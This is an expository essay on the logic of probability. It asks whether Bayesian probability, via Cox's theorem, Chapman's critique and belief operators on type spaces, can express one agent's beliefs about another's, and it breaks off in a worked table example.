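# Whether Bayesian probability can express beliefs about other agents' beliefs

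## Propositions, probabilities and what it means to express a statement

Bayesian probability treats a probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent expects something to be true. An agent is any person or piece of software that holds beliefs and acts on them. Most textbook examples concern beliefs about the physical world, such as the weather or the fall of a die, but agents also hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. For example, a poker player wonders how sure an opponent is of her hand. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2026), in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, describe an automated bidder at an auction that bids high or low depending on how probable it thinks it is that a rival knows the item is rare.

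Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian probability can express beliefs about other agents' beliefs, partly because the phrase "Bayesian probability" has two meanings. It can mean the mathematics of probability measures, which assign numbers to sets of possible situations, or a formal language with fixed rules for what counts as a sentence. A measure may describe a situation that the language has no sentence for.

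The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) names Boole, De Morgan, Ramsey, de Finetti and Carnap among the theorists who stressed the ties between logic and probability or counted their own work on probability as part of logic. The claim that probability theory extends logic belongs to this long tradition, and many Bayesians base it on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Judging this claim requires knowing which logic is meant.

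### The propositional calculus

The propositional calculus is the logic of whole sentences. Its smallest units, called atoms or atomic propositions, are sentences that are treated as true or false without further analysis. Let R be the atom "it rains tomorrow" and W the atom "tonight's forecast is for wet weather". Three connectives turn atoms into longer sentences. "Not R" is true when R is false, "R and W" is true when both parts are true, and "R or W" is true when at least one part is. The connectives can be applied to these longer sentences too, without limit. Logicians read "if R then W" as "not (R and not W)", so it needs no connective of its own.

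The truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its atoms. Two atoms allow four combinations of true and false, and n atoms allow 2ⁿ. A sentence that is true in every combination, such as "R or not R", is a tautology. Two sentences are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every combination.

Any declarative sentence can be an atom, however complicated it is in English, so "Every street in town will flood" can be an atom just as R can. The calculus then doesn't represent the meaning of "every", because it has no quantifiers, the symbols for "all" and "some".

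### States, events and a rain forecast

A state is one complete way things could be. With R and W as the only atoms there are four:

| State | Tomorrow | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | wet | 0.4 |
| 2 | dry | wet | 0.1 |
| 3 | rain | dry | 0.1 |
| 4 | dry | dry | 0.4 |

Ann and Bob live in the same town. Bob sees the forecast tonight and Ann does not. The four numbers are Ann's degrees of belief, and Bob held the same ones before he looked. The table has no column for who sees the forecast.

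An event is a set of states. Each sentence corresponds to the event made up of the states where it is true, so R corresponds to states 1 and 3, and W to states 1 and 2. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two events, "or" to their union, and "not" to the states outside an event. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its states, so P(R) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and P(W) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The forecast is right in states 1 and 4, which together have probability 0.8.

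Mathematicians usually define probability on events, but logicians often assign it directly to sentences, with matching results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a probability function over the sentences of the propositional calculus is any assignment of numbers that meets three conditions: no sentence has a negative probability, every tautology has probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability and that no probability exceeds 1.

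The last condition is the simplest form of the sum rule. When two sentences can be true together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the general rule subtracts it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

For rain or a wet forecast this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is also the sum of states 1, 2 and 3. The product rule brings in conditional probability, the probability of one sentence on the supposition that another is true:

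P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B).

Since P(R and W) is 0.4 and P(W) is 0.5, the probability of rain given a wet forecast is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Given a dry forecast, it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The truth values of R and W determine the truth value of "R and W", but their probabilities do not determine its probability. In the table, R, W and "not W" all have probability 0.5, yet "R and W" has probability 0.4 and "R and not W" has probability 0.1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski and Adams concluded from this that one cannot regard probabilities as a finer scale of truth values.

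### A language for statements about probability

So far the probabilities are outside the language. P is a function on sentences, and "the probability of rain is at least 0.5" is not itself a sentence of the propositional calculus. Reasoning formally about such statements requires a language that contains them.

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, supplied what became the standard one, and published the full version in 1990. They presented it as essentially a formal version of the propositional part of a probabilistic logic that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed in 1986. Its grammar has two levels. On the lower level are the ordinary sentences of the propositional calculus. On the upper level are inequalities between weighted probabilities of those sentences, of the form

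a₁P(φ₁) + … + aₙP(φₙ) ≥ b,

where each φ is a propositional sentence and the a's and b are fixed numbers. "And", "or" and "not" can join these inequalities to one another. Nothing else is a sentence of the upper level. This is the propositional probability calculus in its exact form.

The format covers more than "at least" statements. Multiplying by −1 turns "at least" into "at most", and a pair of inequalities gives an equality. The format can also compare probabilities without giving their values. For instance, P(R and W) − 4P(R and not W) ≥ 0 means that rain with a wet forecast is at least four times as probable as rain with a dry one, and in the example it is exactly four times as probable. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber, using a closely related language, express conditional probabilities without division by moving the divisor to the other side. "The probability of rain given a wet forecast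 is 0.8" becomes "P(W) > 0, and 0.8 × P(W) = P(R and W)". Independence requires that P(R and W) equal P(R) × P(W), but the linear language does not allow products of two unknown probabilities. Fagin and his co-authors also studied an extension that does.

A model for the language, such as the rain table, consists of a set of states, a probability measure on that set, and a specification of which atoms are true in each state. To check whether an inequality is true in a model, we find the event for each propositional sentence, multiply its probability by its weight, add the results and compare the total with b.

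Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, list the proof rules: the laws of the propositional calculus, the rules for handling linear inequalities, and four principles specific to probability. These principles are that probabilities are never negative, that a tautology has probability 1, that equivalent sentences have equal probability, and that P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A). Every sentence that is true in all models has a proof from these rules, because one can rewrite any inequality in terms of complete descriptions, the sentences that specify whether each atom is true or false. With R and W there are four complete descriptions, one for each state, and P(R) ≥ 0.5 becomes P(R and W) + P(R and not W) ≥ 0.5. For n atoms, a set of probability statements becomes a set of linear inequalities in 2ⁿ unknowns, and the statements are consistent when the inequalities have a solution.

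Suppose Ann has forgotten most of the table and remembers only that a wet forecast has probability 0.5 and that rain has probability 0.8 given a wet forecast. State 1 must then have probability 0.4 and state 2 probability 0.1. States 3 and 4 share the remaining 0.5, but she doesn't know how it is divided. The probability of rain is 0.4 plus the probability of state 3, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and both bounds are provable in the calculus. Adding probabilities does not make consistency harder to check in the worst case. Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, call it somewhat surprising that the problem is NP-complete, like the corresponding problem for the plain propositional calculus.

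The grammar allows only propositional sentences inside P( ), a restriction that matters a great deal for beliefs about beliefs. "P(R) ≥ 0.5" belongs to the upper level, so "P(P(R) ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.7" is not a sentence. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár describe the same two-layered pattern, with events inside and statements about their probability outside, as the usual one in a neighbouring tradition that reasons about probability with degrees of truth. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, explains that he and his co-authors left out nested probabilities to keep the presentation simple, and that adding them poses no technical difficulty.

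### Naming a fact and expressing it

A model can contain distinctions that a language cannot express. For example, we can split state 1 into two states, one in which Bob takes an umbrella tomorrow (0.3) and one in which he does not (0.1). The new model is still a valid probability space, but if R and W are the only atoms, no sentence separates the two new states, because both atoms are true in each. Adding an atom U for "Bob takes an umbrella" is enough to separate them.

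One might try the same remedy for Bob's beliefs. Let C be the atom "Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.7", and D the atom "Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.5". Ann can now assign a probability to C, and in that sense represent her belief about Bob's belief.

Given what C and D mean, D follows from C. But in the calculus they are two unrelated atoms, so a probability function that gives "C and not D" the value 1 meets all three conditions. Ann can rule this out by adding the premise P(C and not D) = 0, but she will need another such premise for 0.6, another for 0.65, and so on for every threshold and every subject on which Bob has an opinion. She needs no extra premises for her own beliefs, because the language has structure for them. From P(R) ≥ 0.7, the rules yield both P(R) ≥ 0.5 and P(not R) ≤ 0.3.

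Whether the atom C succeeds depends on how we measure expressive power. *Global vs. Local in Basic Modal Logic* distinguishes two ways to measure the expressive power of a formal language: by how many sentences of ordinary language its formulas paraphrase, or by which properties of structures its formulas define. C works as a paraphrase but fails as a definition, because nothing in the language fixes where C is true. One modeller may make C true in exactly the states where Bob gives rain a probability of 0.7 or more, while another may make it true where Bob is sure of a dry day. The rest of the discussion needs the stricter sense, in which a language expresses a statement if it has a sentence that is true in exactly the situations where the statement holds.

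To show that a language cannot express a statement, it is enough to find two situations where every sentence of the language has the same truth value in both but the statement does not. A sentence that expressed the statement would be true in one situation and false in the other, so no such sentence can exist. The Open Logic Project's *Bisimulations* frames this test as the question of whether any formula holds at only one of two possible worlds.

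By this test, the plain propositional calculus cannot express the statement that Ann gives "R and W" a probability of at least 0.4. Suppose that the forecast is wet and that it does rain. In one situation Ann's degrees of belief are those in the table. In the other she distrusts the forecaster, and her probabilities for the four states are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. R and W are true in both situations, and the truth of a longer sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, so every sentence of the calculus has the same truth value in both. The statement about Ann, however, is true in only one of them. The language of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo can express it, with the sentence P(R and W) ≥ 0.4.

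If two models agree on every sentence of a language but differ on a statement, the language cannot express that statement. But a language can also fail to express a statement when no such pair of models exists. For example, a smaller language that has thresholds such as P(R) ≥ 0.5 but no weighted sums has no single sentence that expresses "rain (R) is at least as probable as a wet forecast (W)", a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Demey and Sack. Yet any two models that agree on all its sentences also agree on this comparison, because the full list of thresholds determines every probability exactly. A single sentence can contain only finitely many thresholds. For any such sentence, there is a model in which R and W are equally probable and no event's probability equals one of those thresholds, except for events with probability 0 or 1. Raising the probability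 of W by too little for any event's probability to cross a threshold leaves the sentence's truth value unchanged but makes the comparison false.

Finding a suitable pair of situations is therefore enough to prove that a statement cannot be expressed, but failing to find one proves little. For Ann and Bob, the same inequalities about rain and forecasts would have to hold in both situations, but Bob would have to be more confident of rain in one than in the other.

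## The claim that probability theory extends logic, and the objection to it

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the boldest version of the claim that probability theory extends logic. His *Probability Theory* (2003) calls the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference (i.e. plausible reasoning) of any kind". By inference he meant deduction when there is enough information for it, and plausible reasoning otherwise. Frequentist statisticians treat a probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of trials, whereas Jaynes applied probabilities to single cases and to any statement that is either true or false.

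The book opens with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jewellery shop's broken window with a bag of jewels. He cannot deduce that the man is a thief, because the man might own the shop and be rescuing his stock on the way home from a masquerade party after a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. The policeman still finds it very plausible that the man is dishonest, and Jaynes wanted exact rules for such judgments.

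In one of his simpler patterns, A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A therefore becomes more plausible. Let A be "it will start to rain by 10 am" and B be "the sky will become cloudy before 10 am". Because A never happens without B, P(A and B) equals P(A), and the product rule gives P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B). This is larger than P(A) whenever A is possible and B was not already certain. Ordinary deduction is the extreme case, where A is certain and B is certain given A, so B is certain too.

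Before deriving his rules, Jaynes sets out the propositional calculus and says that his purposes require no more logic than that. Logicians usually use "logic" to mean first-order logic, also called the predicate calculus, which adds objects, relations between objects, and quantifiers to the propositional calculus. In a 1996 draft of the book, Jaynes dismissed the difference in a passage headed "Nitpicking". He wrote that the quantifiers only abbreviate the phrases "for all" and "there is a", so anyone who writes in plain English already uses as much of the predicate calculus as the work needs.

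### What Cox's theorem assumes and proves

Jaynes's word "unique" rests on the theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox did not start from probabilities. He asked what rules any sensible measure of plausibility must follow. Let A | X stand for the plausibility of sentence A given information X. Later authors tidied up Cox's assumptions, among them the computer scientist Kevin Van Horn. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, explains the assumptions and the objections to them, and Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, condenses one version into five:

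1. A plausibility is a single real number.
2. Logically equivalent sentences have the same plausibility, and no sentence is more plausible than a tautology.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A becomes more plausible.
4. Plausibilities take enough different values. For almost any three numbers in the range, some sentences A, B and C have those numbers as the plausibilities of A, of B given A, and of C given A and B.
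5. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, through a continuous function F that increases in both.

The core of the proof concerns three sentences, A, B and C. Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y that of B given C, and z that of C. We can compute the plausibility of "A and B and C" by grouping A with B, which gives F(F(x, y), z), or by grouping B with C, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Both describe the same sentence, so they must be equal. Every continuous, strictly increasing function that satisfies this equation becomes multiplication after a suitable change of scale. On the new scale, assumption 5 becomes the product rule. A similar argument about "not" makes the values for A and "not A" add up to 1.

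According to the theorem, any system that meets the assumptions is probability theory with its numbers relabelled. For example, a system that reported the square of every probability would qualify, because taking square roots recovers the ordinary probabilities.

Cox's original proof assumes that the function taking the plausibility of a statement to the plausibility of its negation is twice differentiable, which is hardly a common-sense requirement. Van Horn found that the proof also needs an unstated condition, that this function either always rises or always falls. Later versions repair such faults, but critics still dispute the assumptions.

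Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of belief functions, rejects representing a belief with a single number. His example is a person with no idea whether there is life around the star Sirius. Dividing her belief equally between "life" and "no life" gives life 1/2, but dividing it equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" gives life 1/3. Shafer's own theory gives each sentence two numbers, one for belief and one for doubt, so a person can have little of either. Van Horn answers that the two lists represent different information, because whoever writes the longer one already knows that life requires a planet.

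Halpern questions assumption 4. In a problem with finitely many sentences, the equation for F has to hold at only finitely many points. Halpern constructed a finite example intended to show that the theorem fails in such a problem. Van Horn replies that Halpern uses a separate plausibility function for each problem, whereas logic has one relation of logical consequence for all problems.

### A stronger theorem about the same logic

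Van Horn's 2017 paper replaces most of the disputed assumptions. It does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. X is now a sentence of the propositional calculus that contains all the available information, and each of the four requirements keeps some feature of ordinary logical consequence:

- Replacing A or X with an equivalent sentence leaves A | X unchanged.
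- Introducing a new atom as an abbreviation leaves the plausibility of every sentence without that atom unchanged.
- Adding consistent information about unrelated atoms to X changes nothing.
- If A implies B given X, and B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

These imply that plausibilities behave as probabilities, and they also determine their values. P(A given X) is the number of states in which A and X are both true, divided by the number in which X is true. For example, if all we know is "R or W", three of the four combinations of rain and forecast remain. It rains in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3.

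Ann's table gives its four states unequal probabilities, but a rule that counts states can still produce it if we add atoms for unobserved details, as Van Horn does. We can take ten new atoms and let X state that exactly one of them is true. X also states that each of the first four implies rain and a wet forecast, the fifth a dry day and a wet forecast, the sixth rain and a dry forecast, and each of the last four a dry day and a dry forecast. Ten states then satisfy X, and counting them reproduces the table.

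The fourth requirement implies that every state X permits has a probability above zero. One commentator objected to this, and Van Horn replied that X contains everything the reasoner knows, so she has no grounds for excluding a state that X allows. Another reader, commenting on Van Horn's website, Bayesium Analytics, objected to single-number plausibilities from the standpoint of intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not always a theorem. The 2017 paper derives the single number instead of assuming it, but only for classical logic.

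Van Horn's theorem strengthens Jaynes's claim that the rules are unique, but it does not extend the rules to new kinds of sentences. In both theorems, A and X stand for sentences of the propositional calculus, so neither theorem covers sentences about all objects of some kind. The statement "A | X = 0.4" is not one of the sentences that have a plausibility, so the theorems do not cover beliefs about beliefs either.

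### Chapman's objection

In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on his website Meaningness, the former artificial intelligence researcher David Chapman grants that probability theory extends the propositional calculus, which he says was clear to Boole and Venn in the nineteenth century, long before Cox. He objects that Bayesians mistake this for an extension of logic in general and conclude that probability is a complete theory of rationality.

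In a response posted in July 2017, Van Horn agrees that probability theory does not extend the predicate calculus, and says he had thought this too obvious to mention. He thinks Jaynes, who was not trained in mathematical logic, failed to identify which logic he was extending. The dispute is therefore about how much it matters that probability theory leaves out the predicate calculus.

Chapman begins with the standard example that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. In the propositional calculus these are three unrelated atoms, a, b and c, so a and b can be true while c is false. Chapman adds that Jaynes misunderstood the example. The pattern Jaynes calls a strong syllogism, "if A then B; A; therefore B", needs no quantifier, but the argument about Socrates does.

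We can repair the example by adding the premise "if a and b, then c". Van Horn makes this a general policy, requiring any meaning that matters to be part of X. But then we need one premise for Socrates, another for Plato, and so on for every man, and a person who understands "all" has to write them. The thresholds for Bob's confidence in rain led to the same kind of list.

Chapman's next examples are harder to repair. He supposes that 40 per cent of snarks are boojums (both are monsters from a Lewis Carroll poem), which a Bayesian might write as P(boojum given snark) = 0.4. Strictly, "snark" is a category, not a sentence, so it has no probability. Readers take the formula to be about a single creature, which may be a snark and may be a boojum. The notation does not ensure this, so someone could learn that Carlotta is a snark and conclude that Edward is a boojum with probability 0.4. People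 rarely make that mistake, and Chapman accepts that conditional probabilities work well for generalizations about one thing at a time.

His next example involves several things at once. Grues are monsters that eat people in dark caves:

- P(grue given cave) = 0.7
- P(grue given dark) = 0.8
- P(eaten given grue) = 0.9

Here "cave" and "grue" refer to different objects, and a third, the visitor, is only implied. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.9 to estimate a visitor's risk makes sense only if the grue near the cave is also near the visitor and is the one that eats the visitor. The reader has to keep track of this. Predicate calculus instead uses variables to identify the objects: for all x and y, if x is a person and y is a cave and x is in y, the probability that there exists a grue z near x is 0.8. Chapman says that, for probability theory, everything about persons, caves and nearness in this sentence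 is just a long name for an event.

In the last example, Chapman takes it as probable that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. These results should lower our confidence in the generalization, but Chapman holds that reasoning from particular cases to general statements is outside the scope of probability theory.

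That is too strong, at least for counterevidence. Suppose all three figures rest on the same evidence and Edward is certainly a vertebrate. Edward fails to have two fathers only if Arthur is not his father, Harold is not his father, or Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Each of these has probability 0.01, so the probability that at least one is true is at most 0.03. Edward therefore has two fathers with probability at least 0.97, and the generalization that every vertebrate has exactly one father has probability at most 0.03. Only this last step goes beyond the rules of the propositional probability calculus, which treats the generalization as an atom and so cannot derive that it rules out two fathers for Edward. We supplied that premise from our understanding of the sentence.

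### Replies about objects and quantifiers

One common reply is that quantifiers are unnecessary when there are finitely many objects. Van Horn describes the method in discussing Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who built a theory of logical probability on a simple first-order language. Every object gets a name, so "for all x" can be replaced with a long "and" over all the names, and "there exists an x" with a long "or".

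Suppose the only creatures are Arthur, Harold and Edward. "Edward has a father" becomes "Arthur is Edward's father, or Harold is, or Edward is". There are nine atoms of the form "x is y's father", one for each ordered pair of creatures, and so 2⁹ = 512 states. "Every creature has exactly one father" is true in 27 of them. In some of the 27, Edward is his own father, and ruling those out requires a further premise.

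The method is exact as long as the list names every creature. If there is a fourth creature, the long "or" no longer means "Edward has a father". Size is also a problem, since ten creatures need 100 atoms for fatherhood alone, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ states.

Chapman's example also shows where the method stops working. Suppose every vertebrate has a father, the father is also a vertebrate, and no creature is its own ancestor. No finite list of vertebrates can satisfy all three conditions. If we trace Edward's line back from father to father, a name must eventually repeat if the list is finite, and that creature would be its own ancestor.

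Some commentators answer that, when there are infinitely many objects, "for all" is an infinite "and". This is correct for a probability measure. If there is a separate event for the statement holding of each object a, b, c and so on, then the statement holds for all of them in the intersection of these events, and standard probability theory assigns that intersection a probability. The answer is incorrect for the formal language, whose sentences have finite length. Much of the disagreement about quantifiers comes from this difference between the measure and the language.

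Jaynes was wary of infinite sets and allowed them only as limits of finite ones. Van Horn shows that suitable limits exist in a range of cases and says the general problem needs more work. Deciding how much probability to assign to a statement about infinitely many objects is a separate difficulty, which arises again once the language includes quantifiers.

Abolafia wrote a more constructive reply, working through Chapman's formulas one by one and giving each a definite meaning. A state can be pictured as a completed table with a row for every monster and two columns, "snark" and "boojum". In one such table, both entries in Edward's row might be "true", but only the first in Zachary's. The probability measure is defined over all the possible tables. "Snark" is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on the state. Given a state and a monster, it returns the "snark" entry in that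 monster's row.

On this reading, "for all x, P(x is a boojum given x is a snark) = 0.4" makes a claim about every row. The tables in which Edward is both a snark and a boojum must have 40 per cent of the total probability of the tables in which he is a snark. The same must hold for Zachary and every other creature. A sympathetic reader no longer has to work out which creature the formula is about.

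Abolafia's tables also illustrate Van Horn's view that the role of the predicate calculus is to build models and reason about their properties. The objects and relations determine the possible states, and probability theory then distributes belief over those states.

*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply from November 2016, goes further and treats Chapman's complaints as mostly about notation and the ambiguity of English. Its author looked for a specific problem that logic can answer and probability can't, and found none. But Chapman says scientists combine logic and probability without trouble in specific cases. He objects that they then credit probability theory with what the logic contributed.

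He is right on that narrower point. In every successful reply, someone first uses an understanding of "all", "some" and "father of" to choose the states or write the premises. Jaynes's remark about plain English has the same weakness. People reason correctly with "for all" in English, but this does not show that the rules of probability guide them.

### A probability inside "for all" inside a probability

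The formula that Chapman considers hardest combines everything so far:

P(for all x, P(x is a boojum given x is a snark) = 0.4, given that Edward is a snark and a boojum) = 0.8.

In words, after learning about Edward, someone is 80 per cent sure that any snark has a 40 per cent probability of being a boojum. Chapman asks what this would tell us about a particular snark, what happens in the remaining 20 per cent, and whether the inner statement is false if the true figure is 0.400001.

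The formula adds two things to the propositional probability calculus, a quantifier and a probability inside a probability. Either can occur without the other:

| | No quantifier | "For all" |
|---|---|---|
| **No probability inside another** | P(Edward is a boojum) = 0.4 | P(all snarks are boojums) = 0.8 |
| **Probability inside another** | P(P(Edward is a boojum) = 0.4) = 0.8 | Chapman's formula |

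Chapman's three questions concern the bottom row. We can ask all of them about the left-hand sentence in that row, which mentions one monster and has no quantifier.

They have no good answer if both P's stand for the same person's present degrees of belief. A fixed table of probabilities either gives "Edward is a boojum" the value 0.4 or doesn't, so the inner statement is true in every state or false in every state, and its probability is 1 or 0. A value of 0.8 would require the person to be unsure of her own degrees of belief. Abolafia agrees with Chapman that putting a probability inside itself generally makes no sense.

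The formula does make sense if the two P's are different measures. Abolafia lets the inner one vary with the hypothesis under consideration, while the outer one measures belief in the hypotheses. Suppose that on hypothesis H every snark has a probability of 0.4 of being a boojum, independently of the others, and that on hypothesis K the figure is 0.1. Snarks are equally common on both, and Ann begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. She then learns that Edward is a snark and a boojum. Her probability for H becomes

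(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8,

and Chapman's formula is true of her.

His questions now have answers. If Ann hears that Carlotta is also a snark, she gives "Carlotta is a boojum" a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The remaining 20 per cent is her belief in K, under which the figure is 0.1. A figure of 0.400001 would be a third hypothesis, under which the inner statement would be false. If Ann spread her belief smoothly over all figures between 0 and 1, the exact value 0.4 would get probability zero, so she would do better to ask about a range such as 0.3 to 0.5.

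Jaynes also worked on probabilities of probabilities, and devoted a chapter to what he called the Ap distribution. Chapman thinks that it gives some insight but covers only the simplest cases. He writes that "no one yet has an answer to this" in general for formulas that mix probabilities and quantifiers freely. He says that the probabilistic logics studied so far restrict the mixing, and that a general theory is out of reach. The worked example does not refute him, since it gives meaning to a single formula, with hypotheses chosen to suit it. A general theory would have to give meaning to every such formula and provide rules for reasoning with them.

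### From monsters to other agents

None of Chapman's examples contains a second agent with beliefs. Edward, Carlotta, Arthur and Harold are things to reason about, and every probability in the essay is either the reasoner's own or part of a hypothesis she considers. The essay comes closest to discussing other minds near its end, where Chapman remarks that what one person knows may depend on other people's ability to make sense of it, but he gives no formula for this.

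Applying the objection to beliefs about beliefs therefore takes a further step. In the formula about Edward with no quantifier, let the outer P be Ann's, replace the inner P with Bob's, and replace the monster with the weather:

P_Ann(P_Bob(R) ≥ 0.7) ≥ 0.4.

In words, Ann assigns a probability of at least 0.4 to Bob being at least 70 per cent confident of rain. The formula contains no quantifier, but it has one probability inside another, and each is now labelled with the agent who holds it. Ann is uncertain about the inner measure simply because she does not know what Bob thinks.

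Chapman's point that the calculus treats sentences as opaque applies here too, as the atom C for Bob's confidence showed. Suppose that in one situation Bob has seen a wet forecast and gives rain a probability of 0.8, and in another he has not seen the forecast and gives it 0.5. Ann's degrees of belief about rain and forecasts are those in the table in both situations, so every inequality about them has the same truth value in both. But "Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" is true only in the first. The propositional probability calculus, with P given by Ann's table and R and W as its atoms, therefore cannot express that sentence.

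His point about relations applies less well to beliefs. Fatherhood relates one creature to another, and nearness relates a grue to a visitor, but Bob's confidence relates him to something that is true or false. We could write it as a relation between Bob and an object called "rain tomorrow", but we would then need further axioms to connect this object with actual rain and to make Bob's numbers obey the sum rule. Chapman notes that one can axiomatize all of probability theory within the predicate calculus, so such a theory is possible. Even then, Ann's uncertainty about a sentence of that theory would still be a probability about a probability.

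Adding only quantifiers, which the snark, grue and father examples require, therefore either fails to express Ann's belief about Bob or expresses it only indirectly. The direct way to express it is to allow one labelled probability statement inside another. Chapman's remark that no one has a general answer is about combining this nesting freely with quantifiers, and it leaves open whether nesting on its own has a satisfactory theory.

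## Belief operators and type spaces

Between the 1960s and 2001, game theorists and computer scientists developed a satisfactory theory of nested beliefs without quantifiers. It adds one symbol to the language, which turns any sentence into a statement about how probable an agent thinks that sentence is.

### Two situations with the same inequalities

The propositional probability calculus cannot express Bob's confidence in rain, and the same test shows that it cannot express Ann's belief about that confidence. Suppose Ann knows that Bob always checks the forecast, and that his probability for rain is 0.8 after a wet forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. Bob then gives rain a probability of at least 0.7 exactly when the forecast is wet. Ann gives a wet forecast a probability of 0.5, so her probability that Bob gives rain at least 0.7 is also 0.5.

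Suppose instead that Bob's phone is dead, so he can't check the forecast, and Ann knows it. Bob assigns rain a probability of 0.5 in every state, so Ann's probability that he assigns it at least 0.7 is 0.

Ann's probabilities for rain and forecast are the same in both situations, as given in her table. But "Ann gives a probability of at least 0.4 to the claim that Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" is true in the first situation and false in the second, so no sentence of the calculus expresses it.

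If we give Bob his own probability symbol alongside Ann's, we can write P_Bob(R) ≥ 0.7. On an evening with a wet forecast, this is true in the first situation and false in the second. But we still can't distinguish some other pairs of situations this way. Suppose the forecast is wet and Bob has read it, so he gives rain a probability of 0.8. In one version, Ann knows that he always reads the forecast. In the other, she is wrongly certain that his phone is dead and he hasn't read it. Bob's beliefs about the weather are the same in both versions, and so are Ann's. But her probability that he gives rain at least 0.7 is 0.5 if she knows he reads the forecast and 0 if she thinks his phone is dead. To express this difference, we have to put Bob's inequality inside Ann's.

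### Writing Bob's beliefs in as atoms

We could instead bring back the atom C, "Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.7". Ann can then give C a probability of 0.5 in one situation and 0 in the other, which distinguishes the two situations. This approach has problems when Bob has a second belief.

Let N be the atom "Bob gives dry weather a probability of at least 0.7". If Bob obeys the rules of probability, C and N cannot both be true, because his probabilities for rain and dry weather add up to 1. But the calculus does not relate C and N, just as it does not relate C and D, so Ann can give "C and N" probability 1. Real people sometimes hold incoherent beliefs, but a theory in which Bob is also a Bayesian agent has to exclude this case.

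We can exclude it by hand with the premise P_Ann(C and N) = 0. If we use only the ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 55 pairs of thresholds for rain and no rain that add up to more than 1, and each pair needs such a premise. We need other premises to make Bob's probabilities add correctly. For example, if he gives "R and W" at least 0.4 and "R and not W" at least 0.3, he must give R at least 0.7. We also need atoms for Bob's beliefs about Ann's beliefs, such as "Bob gives at least 0.7 to Ann's giving rain at least 0.5". These atoms need their own premises, as does every higher level of beliefs.

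If a problem has a fixed set of statements, the list is finite, and a patient modeller could write it all down. To do so, she would apply the rules of probability to Bob's beliefs, although in her calculus those rules apply only to Ann's.

### The belief operator

Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology II*, states such rules in a formal language. Atoms are sentences, and "not" and "and" form longer sentences as before. If φ is a sentence, i is an agent and r is a fraction between 0 and 1, then "i gives φ a probability of at least r" is also a sentence. We can write it as L_i(r, φ), so L_Bob(0.7, R) means P_Bob(R) ≥ 0.7. The symbol L_i(r, ·) is a belief operator.

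Since φ can be any sentence, it can be one that already contains a belief operator. This gives the sentence that was missing:

L_Ann(0.4, L_Bob(0.7, R)).

The language can express "at most" using "at least". Bob gives rain probability at most 0.3 exactly when he gives "not R" probability at least 0.7, so M_i(r, φ), "i gives φ probability at most r", can abbreviate L_i(1 − r, not φ). "Less than r" is the negation of "at least r".

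The models for this language are type spaces. A type space consists of a set of states, a specification of which atoms are true in each state, and a probability measure over the states for each agent in each state. Bob's measure in one state may differ from his measure in another, so a state fixes what Bob believes as well as what the weather does. The truth condition for the operator is:

L_i(r, φ) is true in a state if agent i's probability measure in that state assigns at least r to the set of states where φ is true.

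For any event, the set of states where Bob gives it probability at least r must also be an event, because Ann's measure assigns probabilities only to events. When there are finitely many states, we can count every set of states as an event, so this condition holds automatically.

As Heifetz and Mongin (2001) point out in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces*, agents have beliefs about states, and the same states determine those beliefs. This makes the definition look circular, but it causes no problem when we evaluate a sentence. To find where L_i(r, φ) is true, we need only know where the shorter sentence φ is true, so we can start with the atoms and work up to longer sentences.

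For the situation in which Ann knows that Bob reads the forecast, four states are enough:

| State | Tomorrow | Forecast | Ann's probability for the state | Bob's probability for rain | L_Bob(0.7, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | wet | 0.4 | 0.8 | true |
| 2 | dry | wet | 0.1 | 0.8 | true |
| 3 | rain | dry | 0.1 | 0.2 | false |
| 4 | dry | dry | 0.4 | 0.2 | false |

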